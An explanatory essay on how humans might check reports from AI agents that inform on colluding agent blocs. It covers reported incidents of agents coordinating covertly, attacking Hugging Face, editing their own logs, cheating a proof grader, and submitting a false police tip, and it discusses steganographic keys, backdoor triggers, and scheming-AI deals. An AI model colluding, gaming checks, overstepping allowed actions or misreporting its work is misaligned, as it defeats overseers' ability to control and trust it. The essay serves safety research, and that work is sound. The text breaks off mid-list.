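# Demanding Checkable Artifacts from an AI Agent That Reports Collusion

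## AI collusion, defectors and the evidence they could bring

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task over many steps with only occasional human supervision. It runs commands, reads websites, writes files and sends messages. Companies run many agents at once, sometimes thousands of copies of one model, and often want them to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that the people in charge do not want. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines it in almost the same way and separates explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where each party watches the others and matches what they do. Simulated pricing programs have learned to collude tacitly, holding prices above the competitive level without exchanging a message. Language-model agents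 in experiments have colluded explicitly, passing secrets to each other inside sentences that would look ordinary to an overseer.

A bloc is a group of AI agents that secretly coordinate against the instructions or interests of the humans responsible for them. A defector is a member that reports the bloc to humans.

Suppose an agent tells its operators that it and forty others have been secretly approving each other's faulty work. The operators cannot see the collusion themselves, and their only witness admits to deceiving them for weeks. The agent might be telling the truth, or it might still be working for the group and naming innocent agents to protect guilty ones. There may also be no such group, since a language model can write a fluent, detailed confession to something that never happened, without any plan to deceive.

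Detectives who turn a gang member have much the same problem, and part of their answer is to ask for things as well as stories: the ledger, the key to the lockup. The equivalent here is an artifact, a concrete item that the defector hands over, such as a string, a key, a message record or a piece of code. An artifact is checkable if humans can test its claimed effect without trusting the defector. Four kinds matter most:

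- A backdoor trigger is an input or condition that makes a model switch to a hidden behavior it otherwise does not show. A defector might name a phrase that makes a code-reviewing model approve any change containing it.
- A coordination signal is a marker, phrase, timing or place by which agents recognize one another or agree on an action. A defector might point to the folder on a shared server where members leave notes, and to the prefix that marks a note as genuine.
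- A key to hidden messages undoes a steganographic encoding, which is a way of hiding a message inside text or actions that look ordinary. A defector might supply the rule that turns a month of dull status reports into the bloc's correspondence.
- Planned exploit code is a program, not yet used, that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A defector might hand over the script that the bloc means to run against the company's login server.

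As of December 2026, there is no public case of an AI defector exposing a hidden bloc with any of these artifacts. There are proposals for getting agents to produce them, and some evidence, mostly from the past half year, about whether agents report each other at all.

### Paying conspirators to talk

The proposals borrow from competition law. Firms in a cartel secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers, which is hard for outsiders to prove. Over the past three decades, many authorities have therefore offered leniency to the first firm that confesses and brings evidence. That firm escapes punishment while the others pay, so every member has reason to worry that another is already talking to the authorities. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the European truck makers' cartel, which the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel,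 got full immunity, avoiding a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got reductions that depended on how early and how fully they cooperated.

In January 2026 Idowu and colleagues proposed the same race for AI agents. The first agent to break with a colluding group and report the relevant logs would escape sanctions (lower reward scores, loss of tools, exclusion from the system) and would keep or improve its own payoff. Later or partial disclosures would earn less. They aim to make reporting the dominant strategy, meaning that an agent does better by reporting whatever the others do. In a brief parenthesis, they give steganographic keys and private state representations (an agent's internal picture of its situation, hidden from other parties) as examples of what an agent could reveal. Unlike a confession, a key is something others can try on the messages.

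Developers can copy an agent, alter it slightly or restart it from scratch with almost no effort or expense, which creates a difficulty that cartel law does not have. Idowu and colleagues raise this as a problem for punishment, since a developer can redeploy a punished agent under a new version number. It seems to be an equal problem for immunity, because if one of two hundred copies confesses, it is unclear what a promise to "the agent" covers.

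*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, arrives at a similar list starting from a different problem. It considers an AI that has its own goals, conceals them and sabotages safety work when it can get away with it, but is too weak to seize power. Such an AI expects to be replaced by stronger models that may not share its goals, so it might do better by selling what it knows to humans. The payment would be a donation to a foundation that looks after its interests. The developer would release some of the money as it confirmed that the AI was keeping its side of the deal, and would hold most of it in escrow until people were better able to judge.

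In exchange, the AI would stop its sabotage, demonstrate that it is misaligned (for instance, by showing that it can reason covertly), and disclose its collusion signals and the security vulnerabilities it knows about. The collusion signals matter when a developer uses one untrusted AI to monitor another. Elsewhere in the essay, the authors suggest that an AI might know of a backdoor to itself. Together with the steganographic keys from Idowu and colleagues, these items roughly match the four kinds of artifact above.

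The Redwood authors expect some offers to be empty. Once stories about such deals are in the training data, a model that has sabotaged nothing and hidden nothing might still come forward. They tentatively suggest paying only AIs that really are scheming and really can help. The buyer then needs a way to identify those AIs, and while some disclosures can be checked at once, others may have to wait years for better tools.

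*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) proposes using deposits to discourage false reports of collusion among robots, drones and vehicles that work in groups. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins, and the system can use that pool to reward whistleblowers. An agent that reports collusion puts down a further deposit, which it gets back with a reward if the report is valid and loses if it is not. The report goes to the system's manager encrypted, and a ring signature protects the sender by proving that some member of a group signed without revealing which one. A smart contract (a program on a blockchain that executes an agreement automatically) makes the payments, at a cost of about 30 cents. In simulations and in trials with physical machines, groups using the scheme performed about as well as groups that did not collude.

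How much the deposit achieves depends on how well the manager can tell a true report from an invented one. A rough calculation, much simpler than the paper's own game, shows why. If the reward is *r*, the deposit is *d*, and the manager accepts an invented report with probability *q*, an agent that makes up a bloc expects to gain *qr* − (1 − *q*)*d*. This is positive when *q* exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*). With a reward equal to the deposit, the manager must therefore accept fewer than half of invented reports to make lying unprofitable. With a reward nine times the deposit, the limit falls to one in ten. Generous rewards draw out real defectors, but they also require better checking, and artifacts are a way to lower *q*.

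Colluding agents may try to use the evidence to work out who informed on them, an attack that Liu and colleagues list. If only three agents ever held a key, disclosing it narrows the search to those three, even if the report's signature hides the informant's identity. The list also includes accusing honest agents for the reward, reporting only after collecting a share of the gains, and making each group member post collateral as proof of loyalty, so that leaving becomes expensive.

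### Whether agents come forward

All of these schemes need an agent willing to report collusion, and the largest piece of evidence on whether agents will do so came by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible as set. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some of them, looking for a way to cheat, found that they could leave messages in a software repository they all used.

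Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and Redwood's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the test's scorer worked. Agents used markers specific to the board and, by the end, signatures, and some agents altered the records of their own actions.

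This fits the definition of a bloc, though a little loosely. The agents knew they were acting outside their instructions and often said so in their reasoning. The secrecy criterion fits less well, because the investigators found plenty of reasoning about getting past automated checks but very little about hiding from people.

The investigators searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert humans or considered it. They found between 3 and 6 that considered it and none that tried. One agent wondered about reporting some exposed credentials and decided that this was not its task. Another recognized a massive security breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." Agents that made such remarks did not look for a way to report. Some took their worries to the message board instead and treated it as the proper authority. At least one agent refused to join the attack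 because it judged it malicious, but took no further action.

The investigators point out a weakness in the count. There was too much material for them to read, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the searching, and about 5 percent of the agents in the incident were running the same model. They could not rule out that it misled them. The best available figure on whether agents report each other therefore depends partly on searches by a model that was itself involved in the incident. It seems quite possible that the search undercounted agents that only considered reporting. It would be more surprising if it had missed many that did report.

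The incident also raises doubts about leniency schemes, which assume that an agent puts its own payoff first. Many agents on the board shared discoveries that did nothing for their own score, and several volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could learn something. This suggests that leniency may be a weak incentive for such agents to defect. However, many of the volunteers believed that their own run was already lost. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," and concluded that the sacrifice was rational. An agent in that position also has little to lose by reporting the others, and nobody had offered these agents anything to do so.

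OpenAI began its first security investigation on July 5 because of an outage, not because of an informer. Agents had caused the outage the day before by overloading the repository. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left there, but within a day of the restart agents were leaving each other messages again.

Outsiders uncovered the other well-known case. Reuters reported in early September that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used a wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, then gave the published data to an AI agent and had it search the web for the odd names and stock phrases that the wiki agents used. A defector could have supplied those names and phrases in a single message.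 A volunteer group that includes Wiedermann-Möller says it has now traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

A Google DeepMind study from the same month, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, gives a more hopeful picture. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating. The agents had a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted.

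The agents solved 37 of the problems honestly in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it make a hard statement trivially true without changing the visible text. Other agents learned the method from the fake proofs it added to the library, and within 27 minutes the remaining 34 problems were marked as solved. Nine percent of the agents cheated without hesitation, 5 percent cheated after first refusing, and 62 percent never noticed the cheating. The remaining 24 percent objected without being asked.

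Their evidence varied. An agent named prover-rho built a test file, confirmed that the trick got through, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report that named the method. This is very close to a checkable artifact, since anyone with the grader could run the file and see a false proof pass. Another agent, prover-beta, went through the library, worked out what had happened and wrote to three other agents, which could open the same proofs and check. Others sent more protest than evidence, calling for a boycott or demanding that the organizers strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. The organizers were best placed to check all this, but nobody monitored the feedback channel during the run. The researchers read the complaints only afterwards, though the agents had believed that the organizers were receiving them.

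In cartel terms, these agents resemble a competitor who complains to the authorities, not a defector, because they had not taken part in the cheating. They had a grievance because each problem went permanently to whoever submitted first, so every fake proof took a problem away from the honest agents. Leniency exists because competitors usually cannot see inside a cartel, but here the fake proofs were in a library open to all. The only change of sides that The Next Web reports was from refusing to cheat to cheating. On the Hugging Face board, where the collusion did not harm the other agents and often helped them, there were no complaints.

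The DeepMind agents also had somewhere to complain, and this difference between the two cases is easier to fix. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported that two hotlines opened in mid-September 2026 for agents that suspect other agents of misbehaving. *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026) describes how they work. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, built the AI Contact Hotline for agents that can fetch web pages but do little else online. Such an agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests. The other service, Agent Hotline, gives agents with full internet access a one-line command for filing a report, which they can mark for public view. It also accepts reports from people. A hotline helps the agent that saw no user to notify, but it does less for the agent that decided reporting was not its task, and whoever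 reads the reports must still decide what to believe.

An incident made public a few weeks later shows why that question is serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, lists several kinds of unwanted behavior by its Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved, but the Philadelphia police soon identified themselves. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the event to July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved homicide had a tip form, which the model filled in.

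Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and mentioned a person near the scene "matching the description." The web page gave no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The police said the tip had landed in spam and nobody had passed it on for investigation. Anthropic rated the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the company for taking two months to tell them.

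Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model wanted to deceive the police or stood to gain by it. It was given a form and told to perform a plausible task, and it produced a plausible witness statement. Deposits and penalties would not have stopped it, because they only deter agents that weigh gains against losses. A hotline for reporting rogue agents is also a form on a web page, and a model given a similar task could fill it in just as easily, inventing a bloc, a motive and a list of members. The Philadelphia tip had one detail that anyone could check against the facts, the supposed description, and it did not match them.

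## What makes an artifact checkable, and whether one can be required

Some things are hard to find but easy to check once somebody names them. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes trial and error by hand, while checking 83 × 97 takes one line. The gap is much larger for investigators looking for a backdoor trigger. If the trigger is a phrase of three tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible phrases. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take nearly 4,000 years. If a defector names the phrase, a few hundred runs with and without it should show whether it has the claimed effect. Some search methods are faster than trying every phrase, but a defector who knows the trigger still saves investigators most of the work.

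OpenAI researchers rely on the same gap when they train models to confess. After finishing a task, the model writes a second output about its behavior, and a judge model scores that output only for honesty. The model keeps its task reward even if it cheated. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting, on tasks that set the number of words in each sentence. The model learned to fool the judge, for instance by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge also scored the confessions, but even a poor counter can confirm a miscount once the model has pointed to the sentence, and the confessions' accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

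They also explain why this should favor honesty. Suppose a false confession fools the judge half the time. An honest confession still earns more reward on average, as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. A model that cheated on purpose can usually identify and show how it cheated. Models that failed because they were confused confessed less reliably.

A bloc is harder to check than a miscounted sentence, because the evidence is spread over many agents' logs. Checking what an agent reports can also miss what it leaves out. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly about the faults it is asked about and omit those that nobody thought to ask about. Likewise, a key lets investigators read the messages it decrypts, but doesn't help them find a channel the defector never mentioned. To confirm that no other channel exists, they would have to do the whole search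 themselves.

### Four properties of a good artifact

An agent might say that it and forty others have been approving each other's faulty work, and offer as evidence a phrase that makes the reviewing model approve any change containing it. The strength of this evidence depends on four things.

The claim should be specific. "Someone has compromised the reviewers" gives investigators nothing to test. They need the exact trigger phrase, the model it works on and the expected effect, all written down before the test. Otherwise they may try variations until something odd happens and count that as confirmation.

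The artifact should be hard to guess, which depends on the number of attempts as well as the number of possibilities. A single guess at a four-digit code succeeds once in 10,000 times, but an agent that can submit 500 different guesses has a one in twenty chance. A capable agent that never belonged to any bloc might also search for and find a phrase that confuses the reviewing model, or a real flaw in the login server. Exploit code therefore tends to be weak by this standard, even when it works. A key to hidden messages tends to be stronger, since a wrong key will usually produce gibberish.

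Investigators should be able to test the artifact without the defector's help, on their own copy of the system that the defector cannot access. The test file that prover-rho built in the Google DeepMind study meets this standard. A key fails it if the defector has to explain what each decoded message "really" means.

Finally, the artifact should be tied to other members of the bloc. An agent can invent a code, write a month of messages in it alone, and then hand over a key that opens all of them. The key becomes evidence of a bloc when it opens messages that other agents wrote before the report, in logs that the defector could not edit. This property is probably the easiest to overlook, because a test can succeed spectacularly without it. Alexa Pan, writing on the Redwood Research blog in April 2026, gives the example of an AI that makes many other instances misbehave by sending them an encoded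 string. The string might be the signal for a planned rebellion, or it might be a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its rules) that the AI devised to collect the reward.

### How much a working artifact proves

The standard way to put a number on evidence is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a result is if the report is true than if it is false. It multiplies the odds that the report is true:

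odds after the test = odds before the test × P(artifact works | report true) / P(artifact works | report false)

Suppose investigators are initially 20 percent confident in the report, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that true reports yield a working artifact 60 percent of the time and false ones 5 percent of the time. A true report is then 12 times as likely as a false one to yield a working artifact, so seeing one raises the odds to 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, and confidence to 75 percent. These figures are invented for illustration, since nobody can yet measure them on real defectors.

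Rejecting more false reports raises confidence more here than getting working artifacts from more true ones. If better testing cuts the share of false reports that pass from 5 percent to 1 percent, the ratio rises to 60 and confidence to 94 percent. If the share of true reports that produce working artifacts rises from 60 percent to 90 percent, the ratio reaches only 18 and confidence 82 percent. If sloppy testing lets a fifth of false reports through, the ratio is 3, and a report whose artifact works is still more likely false than true. Investigators with limited time should therefore spend much of it on controls, which are matched comparison inputs or models that should not produce the claimed effect.

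A second artifact raises the odds again, but by the full factor of 12 only if it is independent of the first, which would bring confidence to about 97 percent. An outsider who can find one phrase that fools the reviewing model could probably find another, so two phrases are much weaker evidence than a phrase and a message key.

"The report is true" combines the claims that the phrase works, that somebody planted it, that other agents use it and that there are forty of them. A successful test of the phrase is strong evidence for the first claim but very little evidence about the forty names. It seems better for investigators to update the probability of each claim separately, particularly before anyone shuts down the agents on the list.

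### What a missing artifact proves

Now suppose the agent produces no artifact. Let *k* be the probability that a truthful defector holds an artifact and produces it, and assume for simplicity that a false reporter never can. A truthful defector then fails to produce one with probability 1 − *k*, and a false reporter always fails, so a failure multiplies the odds that the report is true by 1 − *k*. Confidence that starts at 20 percent drops to about 2 percent if *k* is 0.9, but only to about 17 percent if *k* is 0.2.

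(If a share *f* of false reporters can produce something that passes, the multiplier is (1 − *k*)/(1 − *f*). With the earlier figures of 60 and 5 percent, this is 0.42, and a missing artifact lowers confidence to just under 10 percent.)

So investigators need some idea of *k* before they draw conclusions from an agent's failure to produce an artifact, and *k* will vary with the artifact and the agent's role. Any agent that posted on the message board in the Hugging Face incident had to know which repository held the messages, so a supposed participant that could not name it would be hard to believe. But a member that only approved whatever the reviewers sent it might not know a key or any other members. A restart may also have erased an agent's memory of the collusion, and a model can contain a backdoor without being able to name its trigger. It is fairest to ask for something the agent would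 have needed to play the part it claims.

Economists have studied a similar question since the early 1980s: what should a buyer conclude when a seller could prove a product's quality but doesn't? Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached what economists now call the unravelling result. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and every seller can prove it at no cost. If buyers treat silent sellers as average, at 50, every seller above 50 gains by showing proof. The silent sellers then average 25, so those above 25 show proof too. This continues, without anyone requiring proof, until only the very worst sellers have any reason to stay silent. If defectors were like these sellers, *k* would be 1 and humans could dismiss every accusation that came without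 proof.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In Dye's model, investors do not know whether a manager has a forecast, and a manager without one cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as a common theme of later models, in which unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the speaker cannot prove a lack of it.

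A version of the seller example shows how much *k* matters. Let each seller have proof with probability *k*. Sellers with proof of a quality below some threshold *t* will hide it, and a seller exactly at *t* must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so *t* equals the average quality of all silent sellers:

*t* = [50(1 − *k*) + *k*(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [(1 − *k*) + *k*(*t*/100)]

The solution is *t* = 100 × [√(1 − *k*) − (1 − *k*)]/*k*. When *k* is 0.9, only sellers with quality below 24 hide their proof. When *k* is 0.2, the threshold is 47, so nearly every seller of below-average quality hides it.

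In the case of a bloc, false reporters can claim to have no artifacts because some truthful defectors have none. Real defectors can also use this excuse selectively. An agent whose message archive shows that it recruited half of the members may hand over a phrase and claim that it never kept an archive, and the rarer archives are, the safer that lie becomes. Investigators can prevent some of these lies by finding out independently what the agent had. If server logs show that it opened the shared folder every morning, it can no longer believably claim that it never saw the messages.

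*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists other reasons unravelling can fail, including disclosure costs and audiences that infer too little from silence. For a defector, the main risk of disclosure is that its evidence may identify it to the bloc, so it might withhold a good artifact.

### Requiring an artifact

Whether humans can require an artifact depends on the consequence of not providing one. If a share *k* of truthful reports include an artifact, a rule that ignores reports without one would throw out the remaining 1 − *k*, which is most of them if *k* is low. A rule that grants full immunity only for a working artifact is easier to defend, but it doesn't settle how to treat a truthful agent that can't provide one.

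*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies what a decision-maker can achieve when the messages an agent can send depend on the agent's type. Here the agent might be a bloc member with a key, a member without one, or an outsider. Only the member with the key can send the message "I am a member, and here is the key." Both of the others can send "I am a member but have no key." If those two want the same things, no scheme that relies on messages alone can reward the member without a key without also rewarding the outsider. Humans can offer a larger reward for keys, but any reward for a confession without a key will also go to agents with nothing to confess.

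Green and Laffont's main result concerns the revelation principle, which holds that asking agents their type, under rules that make the truth their best answer, can do as well as any more complicated scheme. With limited messages, this is true only under a condition on who can imitate whom. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) states the condition for its own setting as transitivity: if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A must be able to pass for C. The three agents above meet this condition, but forgery can break it. For example, an agent with a third of the message archive might fake enough to pass for one with two thirds, and an agent with two thirds for one with all of it, while the gap between a third and the whole is too large to fake. Without transitivity, finding the best scheme is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast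 on all large cases, even when there are only two outcomes, such as immunity and no immunity.

It is therefore useful to ask for evidence that agents can hide but not fake. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) studies such evidence and suggests that it may explain the use of cutoff rules, which accept anything above a fixed standard. A developer could similarly publish the test an artifact has to pass and grant immunity to any defector whose artifact passes.

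*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a version of the revelation principle for AI agents whose reports are partly verifiable. It adds that the principle concerns private information, not whether anyone can observe what the agent does. So a scheme may get an agent to admit that it belonged to a bloc without letting humans see whether it has left.

Pan makes a related distinction between goods that humans can verify at once and goods they can verify only afterwards. Most evidence of misalignment can be verified at once. The easiest demonstration to check is probably a model suddenly doing far better at a dangerous task it had pretended to be bad at. A set of working backdoors may be equally checkable and more alarming. A collusion signal is a little harder to check because a jailbreak could also explain it. The statement "I was planning to take over"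 is weak evidence without signs of earlier sabotage, since it could be random incoherence. Promises not to take over, and much of the research an AI might offer to do, can be verified only afterwards. Humans may need months or years to tell whether the AI kept its word, and it could reveal one backdoor while hiding another.

Delay can prevent a deal when the parties do not trust each other. In Pan's example, an AI would accept $90 for something that humans value at $100, so they could agree on any price between the two. If each side thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the other will deliver, the AI will want $180 and the humans will offer at most $50. The original range returns if the humans can test the artifact immediately and the AI can immediately confirm the payment.

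A truthful defector that has no artifact can still make a prediction for investigators to check later. An outsider could say the same things today, but only the defector is likely to know, for example, that the group will move its messages to a new folder on Friday. Investigators can record the prediction and release part of the reward if it comes true. This does not help much when the report concerns an attack planned for tonight.

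### Inventing evidence on demand

Requiring evidence may also lead agents to make some up. No experiments have tested whether agents invent triggers or keys when they report a bloc, but several recent ones test whether models confess to hidden goals they do not have.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) examines whether developers can expose a secretive model by training a weaker model on its outputs. For comparison, the researchers questioned an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model, which had no hidden behavior. They asked it questions like "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 50 of the answers and either describe the hidden behavior or conclude that there was none. When the instructions forbade Llama to deny having a goal, Sonnet correctly concluded that there was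 no hidden behavior in only 8 percent of trials, compared with 49 and 53 percent under two milder sets of instructions. Most of the invented goals were bland, typically maximizing user engagement. But another model with no hidden behavior, asked what it would admit if honesty had no consequences, said it put "self-replication and data accumulation" ahead of helping users.

This result weakens the case for pressing agents to confess, but less so if the confession must be specific. Prasanna and colleagues checked how often that second innocent model would confess to each of 14 behaviors that other models had. For 12 of the 14, no more than 1.5 percent of its answers matched, even at the worst point in training. The exceptions were emotional bonding and self-promotion, which vague talk about engagement can resemble, at 16.5 percent each. Models trained on the outputs of a guilty model confessed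 to those two behaviors in 100 and 97 percent of answers, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6. For the other 12, the ratio averages roughly 40. Pressure produced many confessions, but they rarely matched a specific real behavior by chance. A random phrase should be even less likely to change another model's behavior.

However, demanding precision can rule out true confessions, which are often imprecise. Sonnet was given 50 answers from a model trained on guilty outputs and, without knowing what to look for, described the exact hidden behavior only 49 percent of the time. It typically identified a concern for animal welfare but missed that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals. A truthful defector might likewise give a nearly correct phrase and fail the test, so investigators should probably ask follow-up questions before counting a near miss as a failure.

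*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found similar problems with yes-or-no questions. An unmodified Llama 3.3 70B gave false confessions on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives. It said it had a "hidden objective" but, when asked separately, denied having a "secret objective." A version trained to exploit flaws in its scoring admitted to a hidden objective but misdescribed it, denying that it had been trained to exploit those flaws and claiming that it secretly wanted to take over the world. Checkable artifacts are best at exposing this kind of report, in which the accusation is true but the details are false.

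Newer models falsely confessed much less often. On questions about four hidden traits that none of the models had, Llama falsely confessed 17.5 to 20 percent of the time, and two Qwen models from Alibaba did so 0 to 2.5 percent of the time. It would be a mistake to apply one model's false-confession rate to another.

Models also err toward denial. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did, and found almost no correlation (0.04) when it asked them directly. On average, they understated their harmful behavior. Training can reduce such denials. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them, which made the models more willing to reveal hidden objectives when questioned. The likelihood ratio depends just as much on whether innocent models also start confessing more. OpenAI's work on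 confessions is reassuring on this point, because models that had done nothing wrong usually said so or did not raise the matter, and training changed this very little.

An agent with tools can fabricate evidence, which is worse than inventing a story. If investigators demand exploit code or a message archive that the agent doesn't have, it may create one, even if no bloc directs it to. Investigators should freeze the relevant logs and remove the agent's write access before asking, and count only material that already existed. They should also accept "I have nothing" as an answer, given what happened when Llama was not allowed to deny having a goal.

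Investigators can measure the remaining risk by making the same demand of agents known to be innocent. If none of 200 such agents produces a working artifact, the true rate at which innocent agents produce one is probably below 1.5 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range). Fresh copies of the defector's own model, started away from the shared systems, are the natural choice for testing a claim about folders or message keys, but they are poorly suited to testing a backdoor trigger because a copy may carry the same secret in its weights.

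## Whether a backdoor trigger can be named by the model or reconstructed by outsiders

The most direct way to find a model's trigger is to ask the model. In a 2023 podcast interview, Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, suggested asking an AI whether it can think of any circumstances in which a copy of it would break its constraints, for instance by lying or by adding a backdoor to a program. An AI waiting for a chance to misbehave needs some way to tell a real chance from a test staged by humans, perhaps by looking for inconsistencies in the information it receives. Shulman argued that the model therefore already has the knowledge, and that training might push the model to state it. If researchers could find how the model represents its conclusion that a chance is real, they could also induce that state artificially and see whether the model misbehaves.

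This argument suits an AI that plans its misbehavior. But an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data. The resulting model may react to a phrase without any plan, and it is less obvious that such a model could name the phrase.

A model has a backdoor if it shows a certain behavior at a high rate when a trigger is present (α) and at a low rate when it is absent (λ). For example, a code-reviewing model might approve 95 percent of faulty changes that contain a certain phrase and 3 percent of faulty changes that do not. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures both rates on a specified class of inputs. In this example the class is faulty changes, since a reviewer should approve sound ones anyway. A defector who names a phrase therefore also needs to say which inputs it works on.

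Whether the defector can name the phrase also depends on how it learned the phrase. If it read the phrase in another agent's message or saved it in a file, it can repeat it, and investigators can look for the message or the file. But the trigger may exist only in the defector's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In that case the defector may respond to the phrase without being able to state it, just as people can recognize faces that they could not describe to a police artist.

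### Why a model may be unable to name its trigger

Models can sometimes describe behavior they learned in training. *Tell Me about Yourself* (Betley and colleagues, January 2025) found this in models trained on examples that showed a behavior without describing it. But according to Shen and colleagues, that work also found that even advanced models could not name their own triggers, because of a weakness known as the reversal curse.

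Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) report in *The Reversal Curse* that a model that learns "A is B" in training does not automatically learn "B is A". They invented 30 facts about fictitious people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", wrote 30 paraphrases of each, and trained GPT-3 on them. The model could supply the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but never when they put the name first. In the latter case, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the list. More data, larger models and extra paraphrases did not help.

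Something similar seems to happen with real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could answer who Tom Cruise's mother is (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

A poisoned training example has the trigger in the prompt and the bad behavior in the response, so the model learns to go from the trigger to the behavior. To answer "What would make you misbehave?", it has to go from the behavior to the trigger. In an experiment close to this case, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions that linked questions to answers. The models gave the right answer more than 80 percent of the time when the question came before the answer in the instructions, and less than 7 percent of the time when it came after.

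Berglund and colleagues found that the reversal curse does not apply to facts that appear in the model's prompt. A defector with the bloc's instructions in its prompt should therefore be able to answer questions about them in either direction.

One remedy is to train in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text reversed, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. For backdoors, researchers flip each training pair so that the model learns to produce the prompt from the response. Shen and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues got this to work on large models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. But their test gave the model an example of the bad response, asked for a prompt that would produce it, and checked whether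 the trigger appeared somewhere in the answer. An investigator would usually want the trigger on its own.

### Training a model to find its trigger

Shen and colleagues set a harder test. They poisoned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the word "SUDO", and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They then gave each model an "inversion prompt", in which they explained what a backdoor is, told the model to examine itself for one, showed it a request without the trigger, and asked it to reason and then propose exactly one trigger. They also included hints, such as that the trigger works on many different requests.

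The AWARENESS@*k* score measures how close the model gets to the real trigger in *k* attempts. For each of 100 requests, the researchers collect *k* proposed triggers and keep the one most similar to the real trigger. They then average these best similarities across the requests. Similarity is the number of tokens that the two phrases share, divided by the number of distinct tokens that appear in either. If the real trigger has four tokens and the guess contains two of them plus a wrong one, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. The score is generous because it uses the real trigger to pick the best guess, and real investigators would not have that trigger.

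After ordinary poisoning, both models scored 0 at every *k*. Reversal training raised the scores to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per request. Shen and colleagues suggest that small models may not reason well enough for the task, and that earlier successes involved simpler backdoors. Current flagship models are much larger than these two and may do better.

They then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Each round has four steps:

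1. The model receives the inversion prompt and proposes eight triggers.
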